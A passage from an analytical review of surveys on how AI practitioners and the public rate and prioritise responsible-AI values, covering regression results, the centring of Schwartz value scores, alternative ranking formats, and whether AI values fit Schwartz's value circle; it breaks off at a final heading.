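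### How important the values were in context

Practitioners rated most values lower than the public did. Jakesch and colleagues used a separate regression for each value to estimate the difference between the groups while holding scenario, demographic characteristics, politics and some relevant experience constant. The coefficients below appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1, where one step on the five-point scale equals 0.25. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

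| Value | Practitioners compared with the public | Crowdworkers compared with the public | Streaming compared with banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | −0.08* | 0.005 | −0.08* |
| Safety | −0.057* | −0.020 | −0.09* |
| Performance | −0.052 | 0.002 | −0.12* |
| Accountability | −0.10* | −0.05* | −0.18* |
| Fairness | −0.057* | −0.06* | −0.18* |
| Transparency | −0.09* | −0.032* | −0.16* |
| Autonomy | 0.005 | −0.041* | −0.036 |

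Practitioners and the public differ by less than half a step on every value. The paper's text highlights privacy, safety and performance as the values that practitioners rated lower, presumably based on the ratings before adjustment. After adjustment, the largest differences are in accountability, transparency and privacy, and the difference in performance is not significant.

For most values, ratings differed more between applications than between practitioners and the public. Fairness was rated 0.18 lower for the streaming company than for the bank, about three times the difference between the two groups. Ratings were generally highest in the medical scenario. But the survey is too small to show whether the gap between the groups changes with the application, because some combinations of group and scenario have as few as 28 ratings.

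People within each group also disagreed a lot. Together, the characteristics in the regressions explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings. Knowing about machine learning did not predict lower ratings for any value, so technical knowledge is not an obvious explanation for practitioners' answers. Respondents who knew about user research, which involves studying how people use a product, rated several values higher.

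The crowdworkers' results only partly support the paper's conclusions about them. Jakesch and colleagues describe crowdworkers' priorities as largely in line with the public's and suggest that crowdworkers could offer developers a useful second opinion. But crowdworkers rated four of the seven values significantly lower than the public did, and they differed from the public on fairness as much as practitioners did. Their choices in the first task do resemble the public's more closely.

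### Why practitioners picked fairness more but rated it lower

Practitioners picked fairness more often than the public in the first task but rated it lower in the second, with a coefficient of −0.057. The results are compatible because the first task measured the priority people gave fairness over other values, while the second measured how highly they rated it.

The order within each group's ratings supports this explanation. According to Yamani and colleagues, both groups most often called privacy "extremely important". Next came safety and then performance for the public, and fairness and autonomy for practitioners. Fairness therefore ranked fairly high among practitioners' own ratings, even though the ratings themselves were lower.

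The regression adjusts for politics, but the picks are unadjusted. Practitioners were more liberal than the public, and liberal respondents tended to value fairness more, so politics probably explains some of the practitioners' extra picks of fairness. After adjustment, practitioners rated fairness lower than the public did by about as much as they rated the seven values lower on average, which leaves little sign that they especially favor it. The tasks also differ in that respondents picked from 12 values for AI in general but rated seven values for a particular application.

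Quoting either result alone would be misleading, because practitioners rated fairness lower than the public did but gave it a higher place among their priorities.

Low ratings are also hard to interpret when most people rate most values as very or extremely important. Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues (2024), in *User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems*, expected this problem in their survey of users, so they used best–worst scaling. Respondents see a few principles at a time and choose the most and least important, so nobody can give everything the top rating. This removes differences in how people use rating scales, but it doesn't measure how much they care about the principles overall, so someone who cares deeply about every principle could give the same answers as someone who cares about none.

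### What people chose when values conflicted

All three groups put safety above autonomy and above transparency. Most respondents also put privacy above performance and fairness. Respondents disagreed most about whether performance or fairness mattered more, and the public was almost evenly split. Across the groups, people tended to choose performance for the medical and streaming systems and fairness for the bank and the marketing company.

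Jakesch and colleagues also ran regressions on these answers. A positive coefficient means the group leaned towards the value named first more than the public did.

| Conflict | What most respondents chose | Practitioners | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy or performance | Privacy | −0.060 | −0.079 |
| Privacy or fairness | Privacy | 0.114 | 0.048 |
| Performance or fairness | Divided | −0.091 | 0.152* |
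| Safety or autonomy | Safety | −0.078 | 0.058 |
| Safety or transparency | Safety | 0.062 | 0.015 |

None of the practitioners' coefficients is statistically significant. The paper says that practitioners were more likely than the public to choose fairness over performance, and the coefficient of −0.091 is in that direction. But once the researchers controlled for the other characteristics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

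That does not show that the groups agree. With only 140 practitioners and answers this varied, the margin of error is at least 0.13 in either direction. The true difference could be zero, or more than twice the estimate.

The crowdworkers' result has a different problem. The text says that they were less likely than the public to prioritise performance, but their coefficient of 0.152 means that they leaned towards it. Other results in the same regression confirm that positive coefficients indicate a preference for performance. The coefficients for the medical and streaming scenarios, in which people tended to choose performance, are strongly positive. The coefficient for liberal politics is negative, and the text says that liberals favoured fairness. The sentence about crowdworkers is therefore probably a mistake, unless their unadjusted answers leaned the other way. Anyone citing this result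 should check the data.

In the conflict task, the only significant difference between samples was between crowdworkers and the public. This weakens the claim that practitioners have different priorities, because choosing between values is closer to what developers have to do than rating them one at a time. Yamani and colleagues also describe practitioners and the public as highly aligned in this task.

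Jakesch and colleagues warn against concluding that safety ought to come before autonomy just because most respondents said so. They suggest a more modest use of the results, in guidelines that ask practitioners to justify a decision that goes against a widely shared preference.

### What the survey kept from the SVS

The researchers describe their survey as an adaptation of the SVS, Schwartz's original questionnaire. They kept much of its format but little of the theory and methods behind it.

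| Feature | SVS and its usual analysis | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of values with explanations | 57 values | Kept, with 12 values |
| Importance ratings | From −1 to 7 | Kept for seven values, on a five-point scale |
| What people rate | Guiding principles in their own lives | Dropped; people rate properties of AI systems |
| Anchoring | People first find their most important and most opposed values | Dropped |
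| Several items for each value | Yes | Dropped; one item for each value |
| Circle of compatible and conflicting values | Yes | Dropped; no predicted structure |
| Centring | Scores relative to a person's own average | Dropped; uncentred ratings |
| Tests of measurement invariance | Part of later research on Schwartz's questionnaires | Dropped |
| Scenarios and direct conflicts | No | Added |

Some of these changes were unavoidable, because Schwartz's own values would have been odd requirements for a bank's software. When *ValueCompass* (2024) asked people about human values in connection with AI, many dismissed wealth, ambition, devoutness and enjoying life as irrelevant because AI is not human. A survey about AI needs its own values, and ethics guidelines were a sensible source.

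Using one item for each value is a more serious limitation, because researchers cannot check whether answers about a value are consistent or test for measurement invariance. If practitioners rate accountability lower, they may care less about it, or they may be thinking of legal liability while the public is thinking of the right to appeal. Two or three items for each value would have let the researchers start to separate these explanations and would have reduced random error.

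The missing anchors and uncentred ratings mainly affect the claim that practitioners find the values less important. In the 2022 survey, picking five values may have served as a rough anchor, but respondents did not attach ratings to their picks. Practitioners may be more reluctant to call things "extremely important", perhaps because they are used to working with limited resources. Centring would remove the effect of that reluctance from the comparison, but it would also remove any real difference in overall concern.

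The loss of the circle matters less for comparing two groups on fairness or privacy, but it leaves the survey without a theory of which AI values belong together. In the SVS, researchers can check a surprising result for one value against neighbouring values on the circle. The survey's 12 values have no such arrangement, so an odd result for solidarity or dignity is difficult to tell from noise.

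The evidence that Schwartz collected for the SVS therefore does not apply to the AI survey. The strongest argument for the AI survey is that, unlike Schwartz's questionnaire, it uses three different tasks. A single task would not have shown that practitioners rate fairness lower but pick it more often.

### Replications and similar surveys since 2022

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the survey with new samples of both practitioners and the public. The closest attempts repeated parts of it with only practitioners or without human participants.

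*From Values to Frameworks* set out to replicate and explain the 2022 results. In 30-minute interviews, its researchers asked 11 people who develop, market or sell agentic AI about three dilemmas in manufacturing. They designed each dilemma to put several of the 12 values in conflict. In one, an AI system that schedules workers' shifts turns out to affect some groups more than others. Most participants rarely mentioned the values. They talked about the law, company policy and what customers wanted, and one software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?"

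The interviewers sorted the answers into three ways of reasoning, centred on customers, technical safeguards or ethics, and most participants relied mainly on one. Eleven interviews cannot confirm or refute a survey, and the study had no sample of the general public. But the interviews give reason to question what practitioners' ratings mean, since an engineer may rate privacy highly because the law requires it.

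Yamani and colleagues gave all three tasks to language models, mostly from 2024, and compared the answers with the human results from 2022. They report that the models were closer to practitioners than to the public. For the eight most consistent models, this is clear only in the first task, picking five values, where correlations averaged .79 with practitioners' choices and .47 with the public's. In the rating task, the models were very slightly closer to the public, with averages of .68 for practitioners and .70 for the public. In the conflict task, the averages were .86 for practitioners and .84 for the public. The study has no new human respondents, so it cannot show whether the original gap between practitioners and the public still exists. Its text also gives the size of the public sample as 607, which is the number of crowdworkers.

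Other surveys of practitioners disagree about fairness. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies and found only four, including the 2022 survey, that compared how practitioners prioritise different AI values. Privacy came first in all four, according to the review, although in 2022 this fits practitioners' ratings better than their picks, where fairness led. A 2023 survey by Khan and colleagues also found fairness and transparency fairly high, but surveys by Pant and colleagues in 2024 and Olson and colleagues in 2025 put them below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility. Deng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in setting and sampling, so fairness may not be a stable priority for practitioners in general.

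Practitioners may also have changed. The same review found that many developers in studies from 2019 to 2022 had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, while developers in more recent studies usually had. Practitioners who answered an open call about AI ethics in the earlier period may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Research on the public is similarly mixed. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China. Participants chose between AI systems that followed different combinations of Jobin's 11 principles, which do not include performance, and the researchers inferred from their choices how much each principle mattered to them. Privacy mattered most, followed by justice and fairness, then transparency. Non-maleficence, the principle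 closest to safety, ranked only fifth overall but mattered much more for medical AI.

The public in this experiment placed fairness higher than the American public did in 2022. The two studies differ in country, list of values and method, so it is impossible to say which difference is responsible. In both studies, however, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI did not have noticeably different priorities.

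An average for "the public" can also hide large differences. Carroll and colleagues found that 47% of their participants belonged to a group with no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, reanalysed a 2021 poll of 2,105 American adults about the risks, benefits and regulation of AI. They identified four clusters of people with different shared beliefs, the largest with 1,217 members. Practitioners could therefore differ from the public average and still agree with a large part of the public.

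Two newer comparisons of practitioners or experts with the public measured opinions, not value priorities. Pew Research Center (2025) found that American experts were more optimistic about AI than the public but shared its wish for more personal control over AI. This fits the 2022 ratings, in which practitioners and the public agreed more closely on autonomy than on any other value.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. They recruited both groups through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so neither sample is representative. The groups differed significantly on every statement. In one of the clearest gaps, 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public thought companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. None of the 12 values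 from 2022 directly covers the rights of people whose work is used to train AI, so a new survey that reused them could miss one of the larger disagreements between the two groups.

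## Turning ratings into priorities

Practitioners' lower ratings in the 2022 survey may partly reflect *scale use*, a person's habit of giving high or low ratings regardless of the item. Schwartz corrects for this in basic values by comparing a person's rating of each value with that person's average rating. Researchers can easily do the same with AI values, but it is less clear that they should.

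### How centring works

Researchers call this correction centring. It has three steps:

1. Average the person's ratings of the items for each value.
2. Average the person's ratings of all the items in the questionnaire.
3. Subtract the overall average from the average for each value.

In symbols, person *i*'s centred score for value *j* is

c<sub>ij</sub> = v<sub>ij</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>

where v<sub>ij</sub> is the person's average over the items for that value and m<sub>i</sub> is the average over all items. A positive score means that the value matters more to this person than values do on average. GESIS recommends reversing PVQ-21 answers first, because the questionnaire codes "very much like me" as 1 and "not like me at all" as 6.

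Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, answer two items for each of four values, and a higher number means greater importance.

| Value | Ana's ratings | Average | Centred | Ben's ratings | Average | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +1.0 | 5, 4 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| Self-direction | 5, 5 | 5.0 | +0.5 | 4, 4 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Security | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Power | 3, 3 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 2, 2 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
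| All items | | 4.5 | | | 3.5 | |

Before centring, Ana seems to value power and everything else more than Ben does. After centring, their scores are identical. The calculation doesn't show why Ben's ratings are lower. He may be a cautious rater, or all four values may matter less to him.

Centring does not change the spread of a person's ratings. Someone with the same order of values as Ana who used the whole scale would have centred scores further from zero than hers. Schwartz treats these differences in spread as real, because some people distinguish more sharply between their values than others. Researchers could also remove these differences by dividing each person's scores by their spread, but Schwartz notes that this multiplies the effect of random errors in the answers.

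Another correction, which he describes as the most common, keeps the original scores and adds each person's average rating to the analysis as a covariate. Comparing practitioners and the public on security would then mean comparing people with the same average rating. Centring assumes that a person whose average is one point higher will rate every value one point higher, whereas the covariate method estimates the size of this effect from the data, separately for each value.

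Whether to centre depends on the analysis. GESIS advises using centred scores to compare groups and to correlate values with other characteristics. For factor analysis, multidimensional scaling, reliability and regressions with several values as predictors, it advises using the original scores. The manual *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016) specifies which analyses call for centring with the longer PVQ-RR.

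Anyone comparing practitioners with the averages that GESIS publishes for the PVQ-21 should recalculate those averages from the items, because six of the ten row labels in its table of norms do not match the figures beside them. For example, the security row gives Germany an average of 3.18, which is the average of the two power items. The German average for the two security items is 4.66.

### The cost of scores that must sum to zero

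If each value has the same number of items, a person's centred scores always add up to zero. In the PVQ-21, universalism has an extra item, so the scores add up to zero only if universalism is given more weight. Either way, a high score on one value must be offset by lower scores on others.

This creates negative correlations even between unrelated values. Suppose there are *k* centred scores with equal variance σ² and an average correlation of r̄. Their sum is always zero, so its variance is zero too:

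kσ² + k(k − 1)r̄σ² = 0, which gives r̄ = −1/(k − 1)

The average correlation between centred scores is −.11 with ten values, −.17 with seven and −.33 with four. If a researcher centres ratings of four AI values, a correlation of −.33 between fairness and performance is what the arithmetic produces on average, though it could easily be mistaken for a conflict between them. Because the centred scores have a constant sum, each is determined by the others, so a regression cannot include them all at once.

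After centring, the differences between groups must also sum to zero. If practitioners rated fairness 0.7 points higher than the public and the other six values the same, their overall average would be 0.1 higher. Centring would turn this into a difference of +0.6 for fairness and −0.1 for each of the others. Practitioners would then give privacy, for example, a lower relative priority than the public, but this would not mean that they cared less about it.

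Correlations with outside characteristics have the same limitation. Koscielniak and Bojanowska (2019), in *The Role of Personal Values and Student Achievement in Academic Dishonesty*, centred the PVQ-21 scores of 219 Polish students. Willingness to cheat in exams correlated positively with hedonism, power and stimulation, and negatively with conformity and tradition. The researchers took the opposite signs on opposite sides of the circle as support for Schwartz's theory. With centred scores, though, positive correlations with some values have to be balanced by negative correlations with others. The better evidence for the theory is that the values with the same sign are mostly neighbours on the circle.

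Centring can also change what a correlation appears to mean. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared original and centred scores for 54,673 people in the European Social Survey. Having a sense of direction in life correlated positively with the original scores for all ten values, from .06 to .23. After centring, five of the ten correlations were negative. The correlation between valuing tradition and good health went from −.10 to −.22. The centred figure reflects how highly people value tradition relative to other things, such as excitement and pleasure, which healthier people tended to rate higher.

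### The 2022 ratings after centring

Jakesch and colleagues did not centre their ratings, but their published regression coefficients allow a rough estimate of the effect of centring. The calculation below, which does not appear in their paper, subtracts the average of a group's seven coefficients from each one. One step on the five-point rating scale is probably 0.25 in the coefficients' units.

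| Value | Practitioners: published | Practitioners: relative | Women: published | Women: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | −0.080 | −0.018 | 0.040 | −0.005 |
| Safety | −0.057 | +0.005 | 0.039 | −0.006 |
| Performance | −0.052 | +0.010 | 0.050 | +0.005 |
| Accountability | −0.100 | −0.038 | 0.040 | −0.005 |
| Fairness | −0.057 | +0.005 | 0.050 | +0.005 |
| Transparency | −0.090 | −0.028 | 0.028 | −0.017 |
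| Autonomy | 0.005 | +0.067 | 0.070 | +0.025 |
| Average | −0.062 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |

In the published coefficients, practitioners rated fairness lower than the public did. The difference disappears in the relative figures, so fairness has about the same place among the seven values for both groups. Practitioners rated autonomy about the same as the public did, but it is a higher priority for them because they rated nearly everything else lower. Accountability and transparency are lower for practitioners in both columns.

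Most of the relative differences are too small to be reliable. Among the practitioners' published coefficients, −0.057 is statistically significant and −0.052 is not, which suggests a margin of error between 0.05 and 0.06. The margin for the relative differences is probably similar or a little smaller. Only the difference for autonomy clearly exceeds it, and even that is likely to be partly due to chance because it is the largest of seven.

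Women rated all seven values significantly higher than men did, but none of the relative differences is more than 0.025, or a tenth of a step, so women and men in this survey had nearly the same priorities. The ratings don't show whether women were more concerned about AI or more generous with high ratings. For Black respondents, the published coefficients average 0.042, but the one for fairness is 0.038 above that average, so these respondents seem to have given fairness a higher priority as well as rating most values higher.

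For whole groups, subtracting the average coefficient should give nearly the same result as centring each respondent's ratings first. The results would be identical if all seven regressions used the same predictors, but the predictors differ because each respondent rated the values across three scenarios.

The choice of values to rate is a bigger problem. Respondents rated only seven of the 12 AI values, and the other five included inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity, which practitioners had picked more often than the public. If both groups had rated these three equally, the average difference between their ratings over ten values would be −0.043, and the relative figure for fairness would fall from +0.005 to −0.014. Every centred score depends on which other values are on the list, so researchers can't directly compare centred scores for fairness from surveys with different lists.

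### When the average is more than a habit

Centring makes most sense if a respondent's average rating reflects only a habit of using the scale in a certain way. That is a reasonable starting assumption for basic values, because the items cover the whole circle and so include opposing goals. The PVQ-21 describes one person who thinks people should follow rules even when nobody is watching and another who looks for adventures and likes to take risks. It also describes one who tries not to draw attention and another who wants to be admired. A respondent who answers "very much like me" to all four reveals little about what she would choose, so a very high average is more likely to reflect how she uses the scale.

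A list of AI values has no such opposites. A respondent can coherently give safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability the top rating, meaning that AI systems ought to meet high standards. Developers may find that these properties conflict in a particular product, but people can want one without opposing another. If one person rates all seven values 5 and another rates them all 2, centring gives both people zeros. One may want strict rules for AI and the other may think the whole subject is overblown, but the centred data would not show this disagreement.

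The definition of a basic value also supports centring. Rudnev (2020) points out in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* that this kind of correction is tied to the idea that values are ordered by importance. Schwartz defines basic values as goals that people rank against one another, so a score that leaves out the ranking misses part of the concept. Responsible-AI values aren't defined by ranking, so this argument for centring doesn't apply to them. A law can require a system to be both safe and private, and a survey may reasonably ask how many people want both.

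Even for basic values, a person's average rating may reflect more than a habit of using the scale in a certain way. Borg and Bardi suggest that people with high averages are more "value-guided", meaning that values play a larger part in their lives. In the European data, the average rating correlated between .14 and .24 with five measures of well-being, such as optimism and a sense of direction. Its correlations with religiosity, attending services and meeting friends were lower, between .07 and .11. These correlations are some evidence for the idea, but all the measures were self-reported in the same survey, and people who tend to choose the positive end of any scale would produce much the same pattern.

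There is some evidence that high average ratings don't come from people trying to look good. Schwartz reports that in Finland and Israel, people who tended to present themselves in a flattering light were no more likely to rate values as important. Other habits could still raise averages, such as agreeing with whatever a questionnaire says. Borg and Bardi cite a personality study in which the answers of people with little formal education matched the expected five traits only after a correction for each person's average. Practitioners are more educated than the public, so a similar habit could explain part of the gap in AI ratings. Centring is worth trying for that reason, though it can't settle the matter.

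A new survey could try to measure the habit of giving lower ratings separately, by asking respondents to rate things unrelated to AI, such as the features of a train service, on the same five-point scale. If practitioners also rated those things lower than the public did, scale use would be a more likely explanation of the gap. If they rated trains the same as the public but AI values lower, a real difference in concern would be more likely. Practitioners might also care less about trains, so the extra items should cover several unrelated subjects.

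Researchers could also add AI properties that people might reasonably not care about, such as being entertaining, being cheap to run or having a human-like manner. A respondent who rates these as extremely important, along with safety and fairness, may tend to give high ratings to everything. But adding these properties to the average would change every centred score, so they are more useful for detecting this tendency than for correcting it.

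Researchers should report both the original and the centred results until there is better evidence about how respondents use the rating scale. In the 2022 data, practitioners' lower ratings for accountability and transparency do not depend entirely on which version is used, although the relative differences are small. The result for fairness does depend on the version, so anyone reporting only one should specify which.

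### Asking for priorities directly

Another solution is to make people choose between values, so that they can't rate everything highly. Schwartz distinguishes the absolute importance measured by rating from the relative importance measured by ranking. He usually prefers to derive priorities from ratings, but centred ratings measure priorities only indirectly. In *On the relative importance of personal values*, Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues ask whether centred ratings match explicit comparisons, and they test Schwartz's theory with computerised paired comparisons.

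The formats below all remove the effect of people's habits of giving high or low ratings. In their basic form, they also remove information about the overall level of concern. Because they all share this weakness, the last column lists only other weaknesses.

| Format | What it shows | What else it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a top five | Which values make the cut | Order among the five, and among the rest |
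| Full ranking | The order of all values | Ties, and the size of the gaps |
| Q-sort | A person's whole pattern of priorities | Fine distinctions; usually too few people to estimate group averages |
| Best–worst choice | Order, and roughly how far apart values are | Detail about individuals when there are few sets |
| Paired conflicts | What people choose in a specific conflict | All the pairs that the survey leaves out |
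| Conjoint experiment | How much of one property people give up for another | Anything outside the range of systems on offer |

**Picking a top five** is quick and easy to explain. A respondent who picks five of 12 values ranks each of them above the other seven, which gives 35 of the 66 possible pairwise comparisons. But the cut-off can exaggerate or hide differences between groups. If every practitioner ranks fairness fifth and every member of the public ranks it sixth, all the practitioners will pick it and none of the public will. If every practitioner ranks it first and every member of the public ranks it fifth, everyone will pick it and the groups will look the same.

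**A full ranking** gives all 66 comparisons but is hard for respondents. Psychologist Milton Rokeach's older values survey asks people to rank two lists of 18 values each. Schwartz considered it for the European Social Survey but thought it was too long, and too abstract for people with less education. Respondents usually know which values they would put at the top and bottom, but may order the middle ones fairly arbitrarily. Rankings also don't show the size of the gaps. Someone who finds safety slightly more important than privacy gives the same answer as someone who finds it far more important.

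A Q-sort is a ranking with ties. Respondents sort statements into columns from lowest to highest priority, and each column has a fixed number of places. Zheng, Ren and colleagues used the method to compare people with language models in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026). They wrote 140 moral statements based mainly on Schwartz's 19 values, and 35 people sorted them into nine columns, with eight places in each end column and 28 in the middle one. Because the column sizes were fixed, everyone's ratings had the same average and spread.

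The researchers then used factor analysis to group people who had sorted the statements similarly, whereas questionnaire studies normally use it to group items. They found three shared viewpoints, which they called Empathic Protection, Civic Decency and Liberty & Accountability. Participants also explained their choices for the 16 statements in the two end columns. In a study of AI values, this method could show whether practitioners and the public divide into the same viewpoints, and what people mean by "fair" when they put it at the top. It would not reliably estimate what percentage of either group holds each viewpoint, because Q-sort samples are small and researchers select them for variety. Most members of an online panel are also unlikely to have the patience to sort 140 statements.

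**Best–worst choice**, which Fernholz and colleagues used for AI principles, breaks prioritizing into small steps. Researchers have also used it to create an alternative to the SVS. In Soutar's (2021) example, respondents choose their most and least important guiding principles from each of 11 sets. A value's score is the number of times a person chose it as most important minus the number of times they chose it as least important. Soutar describes the result as at least an interval scale, on which the distances between values are meaningful.

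The method would suit AI values well. The seven values from the 2022 rating task fit into seven sets of three, in which every pair appears together exactly once:

- privacy, safety, performance
- privacy, accountability, fairness
- privacy, transparency, autonomy
- safety, accountability, transparency
- safety, fairness, autonomy
- performance, accountability, autonomy
- performance, fairness, transparency

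Choosing the most and least important of three values ranks all three, so these seven questions cover all 21 pairs. The 2022 conflict task covered five. A list of 13 values would fit into 13 sets of four, again with each pair appearing once. It could include all 12 of the survey's values and one new one, such as the rights of people whose work developers use to train AI.

Best–worst scores avoid the problem of scale use, but they add up to zero for each person, just as centred ratings do, so they also create negative correlations. Random choices also pull scores towards zero, so if the public answered less carefully than practitioners, its priorities would look weaker even if both groups had the same priorities.

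**Paired conflicts**, as in the third task of the 2022 survey, are closer to the decisions developers make. But the answer depends on how the survey explains the conflict as well as on the two values. Asking about all 66 pairs of the survey's 12 values would also take far too long.

Pairwise choices can reveal inconsistent preferences, which a ranking does not allow. Someone might choose privacy over performance, performance over fairness, and fairness over privacy. The 2022 survey included all three conflicts, but respondents answered two of its five conflicts in one scenario and three in another. A person whose answers formed this cycle might therefore have been inconsistent, or might have wanted different things from a bank and a clinic.

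**Conjoint experiments** ask people to choose between or judge systems that differ in several properties at once. Researchers use the answers to estimate how much each property mattered. In *Artificial intelligence ethics by design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2022) used this method to ask 1,099 people in Germany to evaluate versions of an AI tax-fraud detection system that differed in explainability, fairness, security, accountability, accuracy, privacy and machine autonomy. On average, respondents gave these principles roughly equal weight, but the researchers found groups with clearly different preferences.

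Of these formats, only a conjoint experiment can show how much accuracy people would give up for a certain gain in privacy. The share of a system's appeal that it attributes to privacy depends on the range of systems on offer. Suppose that moving from the worst to the best privacy option adds 1.2 points to a system's appeal, and raising accuracy from 80% to 90% adds 0.8. Privacy then accounts for 60% of the total. If the experiment had offered accuracy from 60% to 90% and each percentage point was worth the same, accuracy would have added 2.4 points and privacy's share would have fallen to 33%, even though respondents' preferences were the same. Researchers can therefore use these shares to compare practitioners with the public only if both groups choose from the same systems, and the shares do not measure how important privacy is in general.

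Conjoint experiments can also measure some of the overall level of concern if respondents may reject every system on offer, for example because they think none is safe or fair enough. Best–worst surveys can do something similar by asking, after each set, whether all, some or none of the values are essential in an AI system. For comparing practitioners and the public, best–worst sets with this extra question are probably the best replacement for the 2022 survey's top-five task. The original ratings are still worth keeping because they allow a comparison with the 2022 results and show how much the conclusions depend on the format.

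## Whether AI values form Schwartz's circle

Because Schwartz's values form a circle, researchers can combine neighbouring values and check a surprising score for one value against the scores of its neighbours. They could do the same with AI values such as fairness, privacy and safety only if AI values also formed a circle.

An AI value might have a place on Schwartz's circle, beside the basic value it serves. AI values might also form a circle of their own, in which people who give one value a high priority tend to give its opposite a low one. Finding a place on Schwartz's circle for every AI value would make this second circle more plausible, but researchers can test for it only with people's answers about the AI values themselves.

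### Placing the 12 values

The table gives a suggested place for each of the 12 values in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues. It also shows where Shen, Knearem and colleagues placed similar values in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024). They reviewed 411 papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values, and sorted the values they found into Schwartz's categories. Some matches are approximate because the names differ.

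| AI value | Nearest basic value | Placement by Shen and colleagues | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Universalism | Universalism | Clear |
| Inclusiveness | Universalism | Universalism | Clear |
| Sustainability | Universalism | Universalism, as protecting the environment | Clear |
| Social good | Universalism | Not listed | Fairly clear |
| Dignity | Universalism | Not listed | Fairly clear |
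| Solidarity | Benevolence or universalism | Benevolence, as collectivism | Depends on who belongs to the group |
| Human autonomy | Self-direction | A new category, human-likeness | Clear |
| Privacy | Self-direction | Self-direction | Fairly clear |
| Safety | Security | Conservation | Depends on whose safety |
| Accountability | None obvious | Benevolence | Poor |
| Performance | None obvious | Achievement, as accuracy | Poor |
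| Transparency | None obvious | A new category, human-likeness | Poor |

Nearly half of the values on the list fall under universalism. Fairness fits especially well, since the survey defines a fair system as one that treats everyone equally and the SVS has an item on correcting injustice. Human autonomy is also easy to place, because a system that respects it gives people choices and control over their lives.

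Privacy is harder to place on Schwartz's circle. Someone may want it so they can think and act without being watched, which is close to self-direction, or so they can avoid fraud, which is closer to security. Self-direction and security are opposite each other on the circle.

The definition of safety has a similar problem because it includes both reliable performance and the prevention of harm. Shen and colleagues put reliability under benevolence, robustness under achievement and harmfulness under conformity, and they cite AI safety research as an example of conservation. A single safety rating in the 2022 survey therefore covers ideas that they spread over much of the circle.

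An accountable AI system makes it possible to appeal and to hold somebody else liable. Despite the resemblance, this differs from responsibility, which Schwartz treats as part of benevolence, because being responsible means keeping one's own obligations. People might want accountability out of a concern for justice (universalism) or because they think companies should follow rules (conformity).

Why people want an AI system to perform well probably depends on the system. An accurate film recommendation gives the viewer pleasure, an accurate diagnosis protects the patient, and an accurate loan prediction makes money for the bank. Achievement reasonably describes the motive of the engineer who builds any of these systems, but not what most of the people affected want from them.

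Transparency means that people can understand how a system reached a decision. They might want this so they can make up their own minds, find out whether the system discriminates, or catch dangerous mistakes. The definition gives no reason to prefer one of these motives.

### Do people want the same things from a machine as from themselves?

One reason to expect a poor fit is that AI values describe artefacts. People want a bridge to be strong and cheap, but a preference for strength over cheapness is weak evidence of their goals in life. Schwartz's theory makes no predictions about which properties people want in an artefact such as a bridge.

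The ValueCompass survey provides some evidence on whether AI values form Schwartz's circle. In *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) asked 72 people how far they agreed that AI should do each of 49 things, most of which came from Schwartz's questionnaires. Over 60% strongly agreed that AI should hold itself to a high standard, but respondents mostly rejected AI making independent decisions, although both statements belong to self-direction. Over 60% also strongly agreed that AI should be obedient.

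These answers show that a value can fall on the opposite side of the circle when the question is about a machine. Obedience expresses conformity in a person, but someone who cares about their own independence may want an obedient AI because it serves their self-direction. The answers do not refute the circle, because people can rate two items very differently on average even when the items correlate.

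The word "autonomy" can reverse its meaning in the same way. In ValueCompass it means AI operates without human control, which respondents opposed, while in the 2022 survey it means AI leaves people in control of their lives. Pooling the two under one label would combine nearly opposite questions.

The 2022 survey partly avoids this problem because its definitions mostly concern what a system does to people. Its respondents could still want a property only for practical reasons, so this seems to me the most serious objection considered here.

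### Conflicts that come from engineering

On Schwartz's circle, values conflict because their underlying motives conflict. AI values often conflict for other reasons, as the wording of the five conflicts in the 2022 survey shows. The table counts the steps between the nearest basic values on the circle, with all ten evenly spaced, so neighbours are one step apart and opposites are five.

| Conflict | Why developers face it, according to the survey | Nearest basic values | Steps apart |
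|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy or fairness | Equal treatment may require more sensitive data | Self-direction and universalism | 1 |
| Privacy or performance | Collecting less sensitive data may reduce accuracy | Self-direction and achievement | 3 |
| Performance or fairness | Equal treatment may reduce accuracy | Achievement and universalism | 4 |
| Safety or autonomy | Reducing risks may mean limiting people's choices | Security and self-direction | 5 |
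| Safety or transparency | Reducing risks may mean hiding how the system decides | Security and no obvious partner | Unknown |

Only safety and autonomy are opposites on the circle, and they would conflict even without AI, since parents and governments also restrict people's choices to protect them. Privacy and fairness correspond to neighbouring basic values, which should be compatible. They conflict because developers may need to know people's race or gender to check whether a system treats them equally. A way to check this without sensitive data would remove the conflict without changing anyone's motives.

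Liberal respondents' answers illustrate the difference. In the regressions by Jakesch and colleagues, liberals rated both privacy (coefficient 0.060) and fairness (0.056) significantly higher than conservatives did, as the circle predicts for neighbouring values. When respondents had to choose between the two, liberals leaned towards fairness more than conservatives did.

Researchers should therefore not use forced conflicts as evidence that two AI values are opposites. The evidence has to come from ratings or choices in which respondents are not first told that the values are incompatible.

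### Different applications and missing motives

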